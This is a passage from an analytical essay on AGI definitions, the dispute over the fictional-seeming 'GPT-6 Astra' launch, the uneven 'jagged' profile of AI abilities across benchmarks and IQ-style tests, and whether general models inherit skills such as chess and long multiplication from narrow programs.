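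Chollet gives more ordinary examples, which Yampolskiy also quotes. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers or to reason about spaces with four or more dimensions. They are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. These examples show that some tasks are much harder for people than for machines, but not all of them show that people cannot learn the tasks. Yampolskiy suggests treating a task as unlearnable for humans in practice if an average person would need more than 120 years to learn it.

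Yampolskiy, LeCun and Chollet agree that humans are not fully general, but they draw different conclusions. Yampolskiy reserves the term AGI for a universal learner. LeCun says there is no such thing as AGI and prefers to speak of human-level AI. Chollet distinguishes "generality", the ability to handle the full range of human tasks, from "universality", the ability to handle any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. A machine with generality in Chollet's sense need not be superhuman at anything. The limits of human intelligence therefore do not show which definition of AGI to adopt.

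Yampolskiy's definition also has problems. It concerns what an agent can learn, while Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a system performs. A machine able to learn any subject might know very little when first switched on. The definition may also be impossible to satisfy if read strictly. Any real machine has finite memory, so another possible machine with more memory could always learn a longer list of numbers. No machine could then learn everything that other possible agents could, so none would ever be an AGI.

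The most serious objection is that a definition cannot settle what engineers will build first. Suppose a company builds a machine that matches a typical adult at every task but doesn't exceed people at any. Yampolskiy would call it human-level AI, not AGI, and it might be years before anyone built a universal learner. His formula, "HLAI ≤ AGI = SAI", allows for this, since it places human-level AI (HLAI) at or below AGI and equates AGI with superintelligence (SAI). Under his definitions, the question of how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence becomes the question of how long it takes to get from human-level AI to AGI.

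If we defined an aeroplane as a machine that can cross the Atlantic, it would follow that the first aeroplane could cross the Atlantic, even though the Wright brothers' first flight covered about 37 metres.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The choice of definition became a practical question in September 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back and say AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

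OpenAI was more cautious. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that its launch materials made no formal claim that Astra was AGI. The article found Astra closer than any earlier OpenAI model to the autonomy required by OpenAI's charter. But the charter also requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, and OpenAI's published scores do not show whether Astra does. For example, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, but without a human score on the same tasks, that figure does not show whether it outperforms human workers.

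ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of how well AI systems learn new tasks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition applies the all-skills threshold to learning instead of to existing skills. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this ability with unfamiliar games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 99.9% with one harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 62.7% with another. The first harness let Astra keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. The second, which is the same for every company's models, let it keep only the notes it wrote.

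Which score counts depends on whether AGI is a property of a model or of a whole system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, which supports using the higher score. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. ARC Prize reports both scores but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

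ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI even after the higher score. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they cover only a small part of "any skill a human can" acquire. That decision is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI, since no single test could show that a system can acquire every such skill.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejected the claim. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. In 2024 he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten varied tasks, and AGI Society reports that they would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. By 6 September Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. He does not require success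 at everything, so he disagrees with Brockman and Huang partly about which tasks matter, not only about how many a system must do.

In this dispute, people who set a higher threshold for AGI should expect the first one to arrive later and be more superhuman. If Astra is AGI, the first AGI has already arrived, and like the year-4 machine in the worked example, it is better than people at some things and worse at others. If AGI requires human-level performance at everything, it has not arrived, and Astra's strongest skills have more time to improve before it does.

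Later developments did not settle the matter. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of AI on professional work, and that it remained open whether the model met the charter's standard. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still puts AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Earlier in the year he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. Under an all-skills threshold, any one of these gaps would rule out AGI.

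One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by management professor Ethan Mollick, uses a majority rule, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This excludes physical work and dealing with other people. Mollick tested Claude Fable 5.2, a later model from Anthropic, which designed six games for a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys. The games worked on the first attempt, but he called the model only "almost" AGI because it remained well behind people at important parts of many tasks.

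## How uneven are the abilities of general AI systems?

In a passage from the 1990s that Yampolskiy quotes, Hans Moravec forecast the order in which machines would catch up with people. He pictured human abilities as a landscape being flooded, with arithmetic in the lowlands and movement and social skill on the peaks. He wrote that the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when computers put human calculators and record clerks out of work, and had since reached foothills such as chess. He expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years if it kept rising at the same rate.

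Moravec was right that machines would reach the human level at different times in different skills, which is premise 2, but he was less right about the order. Ethan Mollick's *Superhuman?*, written for One Useful Thing when GPT-4 was among the leading models, describes a trial of a medical language model from Google in which 149 actors playing patients exchanged text messages with either the model or one of 20 primary care doctors. Doctors who judged the conversations rated the model higher on 28 of 32 criteria and equal on the other four. The actors preferred it on 24 of 26 scales of empathy and judgement. Text messages leave out facial expression and tone of voice, so the trial covers only part of what Moravec meant by social interaction, but machines reached the human level in that part much earlier than his map suggests.

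In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and their colleagues introduced the term "jagged frontier" for this finer kind of unevenness, in a study of management consultants who worked with GPT-4. The frontier separates the tasks an AI does well from those it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. In Mollick's medical example, GPT-4 could give a good diagnosis and then get the simple arithmetic of the prescription wrong.

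Moravec's map gives each broad skill a single height, but AI abilities also vary between tasks within a single job, a pattern called the jagged frontier. A finer list of skills will therefore reveal more gaps. A system that seems to have mastered medicine may fall short of the all-skills threshold once the list names each thing a doctor does.

### The Hendrycks profile

Hendrycks and colleagues quantify this unevenness by splitting each of their ten broad abilities into narrower ones and assigning points to each. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, they assign four points to induction, two to deduction, two to theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and one each to planning and adapting to unstated rules.

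Anyone can grade a system by hand against these tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a list of tasks to a fixed set of questions because automatic tests tend to cover their subject inadequately and a list should stay useful for longer. They also recommend rewording test questions to see whether the score drops, because companies sometimes train models on material very similar to a known test.

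| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

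GPT-4 scored highest on general knowledge and zero on four of the ten abilities tested. Some of those zeros are due more to the tested version's inability to take in images or sound than to poor thinking.

The table understates the unevenness because the ten-point cap hides how far a system exceeds a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current systems as narrower than such adults overall but "far smarter on some specific tasks". They acknowledge that equal weighting is only one reasonable choice and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

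In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so evidence about later models has to come from other tests.

### Language models and the IQ test

A standard intelligence test gives a more direct comparison with people, because its publishers have already tested a large human sample. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from about 2024, on adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the intelligence test clinicians use most. Trained clinical psychologists scored the answers.

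Five of the six models scored at or above the 99th percentile in verbal comprehension, and all six did in working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which involves visual patterns and puzzles, five scored below the 1st percentile, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the 10th. People who are strong in one of these abilities tend to be strong in the others, so very few people would score this way.

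GPT-4 Turbo scored above the 99.9th percentile for working memory on the Wechsler scale, while GPT-4, an earlier version, earned only two of ten points for it in the Hendrycks profile, because the tasks differed. The Wechsler tests of working memory use digits, letters and sums. GPT-4 earned its two Hendrycks points with full marks on text, and lost the other eight on sounds, images and combinations of the two. The shape of a profile therefore depends on which tasks the testers put under each heading, since one heading can cover both a great strength and a great weakness.

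*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found a similar contrast in newer systems, including two of Google's Gemini 3 models. It estimates each system's level on eight abilities. Knowledge of facts and meanings, language, and social cognition were among the strongest. Planning and simulating actions, choosing means to an end, and object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. Children develop these abilities in a very different order, acquiring object permanence long before they can talk. The ranking alone doesn't show how the systems compare with humans on each ability.

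### When the comparison with people is fair

A percentile score on a test depends on who else took it. According to Mollick's essay, OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A later analysis put it in the 69th percentile overall and in the 48th among people who passed. The same essay cites an experiment in which an AI was 87% more likely than an average human opponent to win someone over in a debate. That result does not show that the AI could beat the best debaters.

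Some tests give AI models an aid that people taking the human version don't get. To find the limits of newer models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote their own set of nine tests, the AIQ Benchmark. Its working memory questions use sequences of up to 1,600 digits or letters, while the Wechsler test stops at nine. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of these questions correctly. But the sequence stays in the prompt next to the four possible answers, so the model can refer to it while answering. A fairer comparison would be with a person matching rows of digits on a printed page, who could do it slowly and with occasional mistakes. The perfect scores are therefore better evidence of speed and accuracy than of superhuman memory.

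ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games, has the opposite bias. Its designers chose games that people can solve, so a perfect score can show that a system matches people but not that it surpasses them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and 62.7% with two different harnesses, and both scores measure what it can learn during a game. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* adds that "the learning dies with the run", whereas a person who had solved the games would still know something about them days later. A system could therefore play almost perfectly and still get the zero that GPT-5 received for storing memories.

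Good comparisons do not yet exist for several abilities. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their ten faculties only with hypothetical profiles. They warn that a system's results can vary widely across repeated attempts at the same task, especially if the task has many steps. When they announced the framework, Google also launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five of the ten faculties where tests were most lacking: learning, attention, executive functions, social cognition, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Published comparisons favor abilities that are easy to test, so a complete profile might look more or less uneven than current ones.

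### The general factor in benchmark scores

Despite this unevenness, a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

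In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people, observing that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the modern version of his method to AI, treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test.

The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test takers. With five tests on a common scale, the total variation equals 5. If the scores were unrelated, each component would account for 1, or 20%. Krakauer analysed 19 models on benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The largest component accounted for 4.5 of the 5, or 90%. In people, the figure is typically 40–60%. Krakauer also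 cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66% across 591 models.

Part of this agreement arises because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. A sample that mixes models from different years will therefore show high correlations even if models of the same age differ a good deal. Epoch AI cautions for this reason about some of its own figures, including those for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Krakauer tested the effect by subtracting the steady improvement over time from each score, and the general factor still explained 77% of the remaining variation.

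Other causes are harder to correct for. Developers train their models on much the same internet text and tune them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Both practices could make scores rise together even if no single ability underlies them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes practical use of the correlations. According to Epoch AI, it combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that people can compare models even when no single test is both easy enough for the old ones and hard enough for the new. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

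1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability increases beyond that point, the expected score rises towards 100%, quickly on a steep benchmark and gradually on a shallow one. Models tested on two benchmarks link their scales, so the method can compare models from 2020 and 2025 on a single scale even if they share no test.

The index's scale has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The statistical model's assumptions determine the size of each step. The index is therefore good for ranking models but poor for judging how far any of them is above or below people.

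### Why a general factor does not make the profile human

Correlations describe differences between models, while Premise 2 is about how much one model's abilities differ when each is measured against people. An invented example shows how independent these two kinds of difference can be.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Model Q | 60 | 70 | 20 |
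| Model R | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Typical person | 50 | 60 | 90 |

The models rank in the same order on all three tests, with equal steps between them, so every correlation is exactly 1 and a single factor explains all the variation. Yet Model R is well ahead of the person at mathematics and writing and far behind at spatial puzzles. The analysis misses this because it begins by subtracting each test's average across the models, which removes any weakness they all share.

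Real systems seem to follow this pattern. The workplace study found that the AI systems' profiles had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in overall level, as a strong general factor would produce. That shared shape can still be unusual by human standards. ARC Prize built its games around the difference between AI and human profiles, using puzzles that were easy for people but very hard for the models of the time.

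A general factor also doesn't guarantee that the gaps close. Two skills can improve together with every new model and still reach the human level many models apart. In the example, mathematics passed the human level between Models P and Q. If each model after R gained another ten points on spatial puzzles, the sixth would be the first to match the person on them.

The factor is, however, evidence against another kind of unevenness, in which one company's model excels at mathematics and a rival's at writing. Such differences exist but are smaller. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second that was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions on its own, and worse at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness"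 after Anthropic's Claude models.

Researchers disagree about how many such factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three found in a 2023 study by Burnell and others: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024. As Krakauer points out, the second figure rests on only four models, so the decline needs checking with more data.

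Systems can differ greatly on particular tasks even when the second factor is small. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates language models by having them play games against one another. In one of its two sets of ratings, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level overall, at 247 and 243 points. At checkers, Opus 5 ranked 6th of 39 models and Sol 27th, and Opus 5 won all four games between them. Four games is a small sample, but the ranks also reflect results against other models.

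### Are the weak abilities catching up?

In the two Hendrycks profiles, GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Seeing and hearing account for ten of those points, reasoning for seven and mathematics for six. The scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not rise. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which discusses the same scores, names visual processing and continual learning as the largest remaining problems.

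The AIQ Benchmark tracks vision further, across six Gemini models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of its tests are especially useful to compare because they use the same mathematics. In one, the model reads a description of a few balanced scales with coloured shapes on them, and in the other it sees a drawing. It then has to work out which shapes would balance another scale.

| Test (percentage correct) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
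|---|---|---|---|
| Balance puzzles in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balance puzzles in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |
| Reversing a sequence of digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |

The models learned to solve the puzzles in words before they could solve them in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored about 20 points lower on the picture version. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on both versions, but both scores are close to the maximum, so the test could no longer show a difference even if the model were still much better with words.

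Galatzer-Levy and colleagues read their results more pessimistically. They describe the models' grasp of visual scenes as "largely stagnant" and suspect that the way developers build the models limits it, though they also mention a shortage of visual training material. Their main evidence is a test using pictures with a missing element, such as an essential part of an object. Scores stayed between 53% and 55% for the first three models, then rose to 63%, 69% and 80%. Because the test has only 49 pictures, the true value of the last score could plausibly lie anywhere from 65% to 90%. Even so, "slow" describes the progress better than "stagnant". It is unclear whether 80% is below the human level, because the benchmark scores models against one another and not against people.

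Memory has been harder to improve. Developers have mostly worked around the problem by giving models longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and letting them search databases. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions". A model with a long context window can hold an entire codebase while it works, which makes it appear to know the code. But this method takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. Astra's notes to itself in ARC Prize's games are the same kind of substitute.

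The gaps are closing at very different rates. Developers greatly narrowed the visual gap within about two years, in part by training models on images as well as text. Learning from experience may require a change in how models work, because an ordinary language model's internal settings stay fixed after training. That change could come soon or take many years, and benchmark trends are little help in predicting when. Under the all-skills threshold, its timing matters more than the timing of any further gain in mathematics.

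### Russell's forecast about reading

In 2018, Stuart Russell claimed that a machine able to read would soon have read everything and would surpass all human achievement. He imagined that the machine would first learn to understand text and then read the world's books. Language models instead learned to understand text from the reading itself, as developers trained them to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of writing.

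He was right about breadth. On the Wechsler test of general information, all six models from 2024 scored above the 99.9th percentile. MMLU, a hard multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, measures range better. According to *Superhuman?*, people without special training score about 35% on it and experts about 90% in their own fields. Meta's Llama 3 already reached 86% across all subjects. No person is close to expert level in so many fields. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd calls current systems superhuman at reading text and recalling information, and notes that they know more languages than any human.

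Wide reading did not make AI systems superior at everything, or even at every use of knowledge. GPT-5 earned nine of ten points for general knowledge but none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The models given Wechsler tests that knew more than almost anyone were worse at visual puzzles than at least 90% of people. Russell had allowed for such unevenness when he predicted that early systems would be "very spiky". That qualification has held up better than the idea that a machine would surpass people once it could read.

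## Do general systems inherit the skills of narrow ones?

The inheritance premise (premise 3) concerns skills that a language model does not learn just from reading, such as those of chess engines and calculators. Yampolskiy's single agent would have all of these skills, but in practice a general system has a skill only if its developers supply it or its training happens to produce it.

### Why a skill stays in its program

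A chess engine has two main parts, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) explain in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. A search explores candidate moves, the replies to them and the moves after that. An evaluator scores each resulting position in hundredths of a pawn. The engine picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well. Suppose taking a knight wins material but allows checkmate two moves later. An evaluator applied only to the next position might favour the capture, but the search would find the checkmate.

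Programmers wrote the evaluation rules by hand for IBM's Deep Blue, the first chess engine to defeat a world champion. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game, played against itself, and trained a neural network on the results to judge positions and suggest moves.

An ordinary language model has no such search or evaluator. It produces text one piece at a time, and it can examine a line of play only by writing it out or by using whatever look-ahead it learned in training. Its training text may include the code of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, but training on that code does not enable the model to run it, just as studying the code does not enable a person to calculate like the engine.

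Skills do not pass automatically between narrow programs either. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the chess network cannot play Go.

### Chess without an engine

General models now play decent chess without engines, but they are still far weaker than strong human players. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against eight engines of varying strength, then estimated its rating on the scale used by Lichess, a chess website.

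| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

On such a scale, a player rated D points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points in their games. The median grandmaster is rated 529 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and should therefore take about 95% of the points in a long match. The best engines are stronger than any grandmaster. The ratings are rough because each model played only 32 games, but the gap is too large to be due to sampling error.

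The models have improved quickly. The strongest model tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, had a rating of about 758, only slightly above the average player. That rating is on a different scale from the newer ones, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. The study also found that better reasoning models played better chess, which suggests that some of the improvement came from general reasoning.

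Newer models are probably stronger still. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating across the ten games in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, which include chess. Its rating is 197 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which by the formula above means an expected score of about 76% against that model. But these ratings come only from matches between language models, so they don't measure how close the leader is to a grandmaster or an engine.

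### Long multiplication without a calculator

A model's accuracy at arithmetic depends heavily on whether it is allowed to write out its working. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models from 2025 and earlier to add two numbers and "write just the answer", with 100 problems for each length from one to 100 digits. Most models made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which usually calculated the sum with a short program.

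Multiplication is harder because it takes more steps. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) presented problems as numerals, words, pictures and sound. The models' accuracy fell towards zero as the amount of arithmetic grew. They read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the errors came mainly from calculating.

The best models do much better when they can reason at length. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 sums and products on 31 October 2026, allowing up to 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) for working and answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, including all 20 products of two 20-digit numbers. Their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

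| Model | Products of 20-digit numbers | Sums of 1,000-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

An informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), had similar results. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all 35 of its multiplications, the hardest of which used nine-digit numbers. No model had passed the hardest problem in May 2025, but that comparison is unreliable because the test's JavaScript code had rounded the expected answer, making it wrong.

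Few people could multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, and on paper the job takes 400 single-digit multiplications and a long addition. The leading models are therefore almost certainly superhuman at this task compared with a person who has no calculator. They are still worse than a calculator program, which adds 1,000-digit numbers correctly every time. The models' mistakes are also hard to spot. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave complete, confident-looking answers with anywhere from one to 637 wrong digits.

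So a general system can exceed people at a skill without matching the narrow program, and the argument requires only that it exceed people. By that standard, the premise holds for arithmetic even without tools, but not yet for chess.

### Calling the narrow program as a tool

The simplest way for a general system to gain a narrow program's skill is to use the program. The system has to recognise that a problem calls for the program, translate the problem into a form the program accepts, run it, and interpret the result. The program works at full strength, but a mistake at any other step can still make the answer wrong.

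Mohsenvand measured the first two steps in a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Given four examples, the original model called for exact calculation in only 81% of the cases that needed it. Further training raised this to 99%. The trained model then wrote the correct calculation for 93% of word problems. In the other 7%, it wrote the wrong calculation, which even a perfect calculator could not fix.

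Larger models have the same difficulty with harder problems. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways of solving algorithmic problems. Both leading models tested did best when they wrote a program and had a computer run it. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved only 54% of the problems this way and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 78%. In four older models, most failures were wrong answers from code that ran but described the wrong calculation, and far fewer came from code that would not run.

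Chess is much easier to hand over, because a short line of text describes any position completely and the engine returns a move. Any general system that can pass on that line and read the reply plays at the engine's level. For tasks this well defined, the inheritance premise is almost trivially true of an AGI that can use software. For tasks such as planning a factory's schedule, most of the difficulty lies in deciding which goals and limits to give the program, and the general system needs that skill itself.

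### Training on the narrow program's answers

Developers can also try to build the skill into the general model. They run the narrow program on many inputs, record its answers, and train the model to reproduce them. If this works, the model no longer needs the program.

The method can produce very strong chess players. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama language model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630 against versions of Stockfish. That is grandmaster level, though the rating scale differs from the one Bhaskar and colleagues used. The result does not show that a model can reach this strength and remain a good general assistant.

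The training examples also limit what the model learns. The same paper describes an earlier language model that played well as White but lost every game as Black. In its training games, the strong engine had always played White. An engine doesn't have this problem, because its search works the same way for both sides.

Multiplication shows another limit. Each digit in the middle of a long product depends on many digits of both numbers, plus the carries from earlier columns. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, does not learn these distant connections under standard training, but did learn them when its training first spelled out the intermediate steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a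 single line. When the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, uses a similar idea. It lays out a problem in columns, as on paper, and shows a small model only three cells at a time. The model outputs a digit, anything to carry, and the next operation. An ordinary program writes these down and moves the view. Only 2,446 views can occur, so Mohsenvand could check the model on every one. It got 12 right before training and all of them right afterwards, which guarantees exact answers for numbers of any length as long as the surrounding program works correctly. Training on answers succeeded because Mohsenvand divided the skill into steps small enough to test completely.

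A more direct approach is to put the mechanism inside the model. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, converted an arithmetic circuit into extra weights and attached them to two existing language models without any training. On 1,200 six-digit problems, the models answered 99% and 100% correctly. When Sah instead fine-tuned the same models on 12,800 examples, they reached only 42% and 62%. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, but it suggests that some skills are easier to build into a model than to train. But the circuit handles only addition, subtraction and multiplication of fixed sizes, and nobody knows how to write down a circuit for most skills.

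### Reusing the method

A third route is to apply the method that made the narrow program strong. AlphaZero's network suggested promising moves, a search looked further ahead and found better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those better moves immediately. The cycle then repeated with a stronger network.

Bhaskar and colleagues adapted this cycle to a language model that explains its moves. They connected a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at close to a superhuman level even without search. They taught the language model to read Leela's internal signals by asking it questions about where the pieces stood and what they could do. In each round, the system explained a position and the positions after its three most promising moves. A second language model combined these into a better explanation of the original position. Stockfish filtered out bad moves,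 and the rest became training material for the next round.

Over seven rounds, the system's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster and about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model. But a general system can contain an expert network and still be unable to use what it computes. In one test, the researchers kept Leela connected but skipped the lessons on reading its signals, and the system found an acceptable first move in only 1.3% of tactical puzzles, against 73.9% with the lessons.

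The finished system also inherited some parts of chess skill better than others. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated the system's use of chess concepts at 2.76 on a five-point scale and GPT-5.6 Sol's own explanations at 3.61. The judge may be biased towards its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that their training cannot teach the system to describe ideas it has never seen put into words.

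### From AlphaProof to general models at the Olympiad

Mathematics is the clearest case of a method moving from specialised systems to general ones. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a school students' contest of six problems worth seven points each.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. A language model suggested points and lines to add to a diagram, and a rule-based program worked out what followed from them. AlphaProof handled the other subjects, writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. To prepare its training problems, a language model translated a large collection of problems written in ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs using AlphaZero's learning method. It trained on each proof that passed the check, which helped it solve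 harder problems.

People translated the six contest problems into formal language. AlphaProof solved three and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one, for a total of 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

A year later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, scoring 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits. The Olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

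The general models did this without calling AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry. Like AlphaProof, they were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the successful ones. Google said its training also drew on theorem-proving data, so the second route may have contributed too. OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time for each answer.

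The general models lack one of AlphaProof's strengths, which is that a computer can confirm its Lean proofs are correct. They write proofs in ordinary language, which a person has to read and may miss an error in. The same trade-off appears in arithmetic, where language models now solve very long multiplications but cannot guarantee the answer as a calculator can.

The case is weaker evidence for the inheritance premise than it first seems, because the specialised systems that the general models overtook were not superhuman. The 2024 systems fell short of gold, and in 2025 a few students earned full marks while both AI models missed a problem. The case shows how quickly a useful method can spread, but not that a general system will reproduce a skill in which a narrow program is already far ahead of everyone.

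### When one skill damages another

Neural networks use the same parameters for many tasks, so training a network on one task can harm its performance on another, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore may not be able to build a single model with every skill just by adding skills one at a time.

Mohsenvand found that an early version of the arithmetic training made the small model only 0.65% worse at predicting ordinary text, by the standard measure, but lowered its accuracy at following instructions by 16.4 percentage points. Testing only text prediction would not have revealed most of the damage.

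A later stage trained the model to decide when to calculate exactly, but this made it worse at mathematics questions that take several steps of reasoning. One version, trained on artificial conversations, lost 31.2 points on grade-school word problems. Adding worked solutions written by the original model reduced the loss to 6.4 points, and further changes reduced it to 1.6 on the problems used during development. On new problems, the final version was still 5.8 points worse than the original.

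The most reliable way to protect the older skills was to keep the new training separate. Mohsenvand put the arithmetic training in an added component that the software can switch off. With the component off, the model behaves exactly as it did before, bit for bit. But a component that the system switches on for one job is more like a tool than a skill of the whole model.

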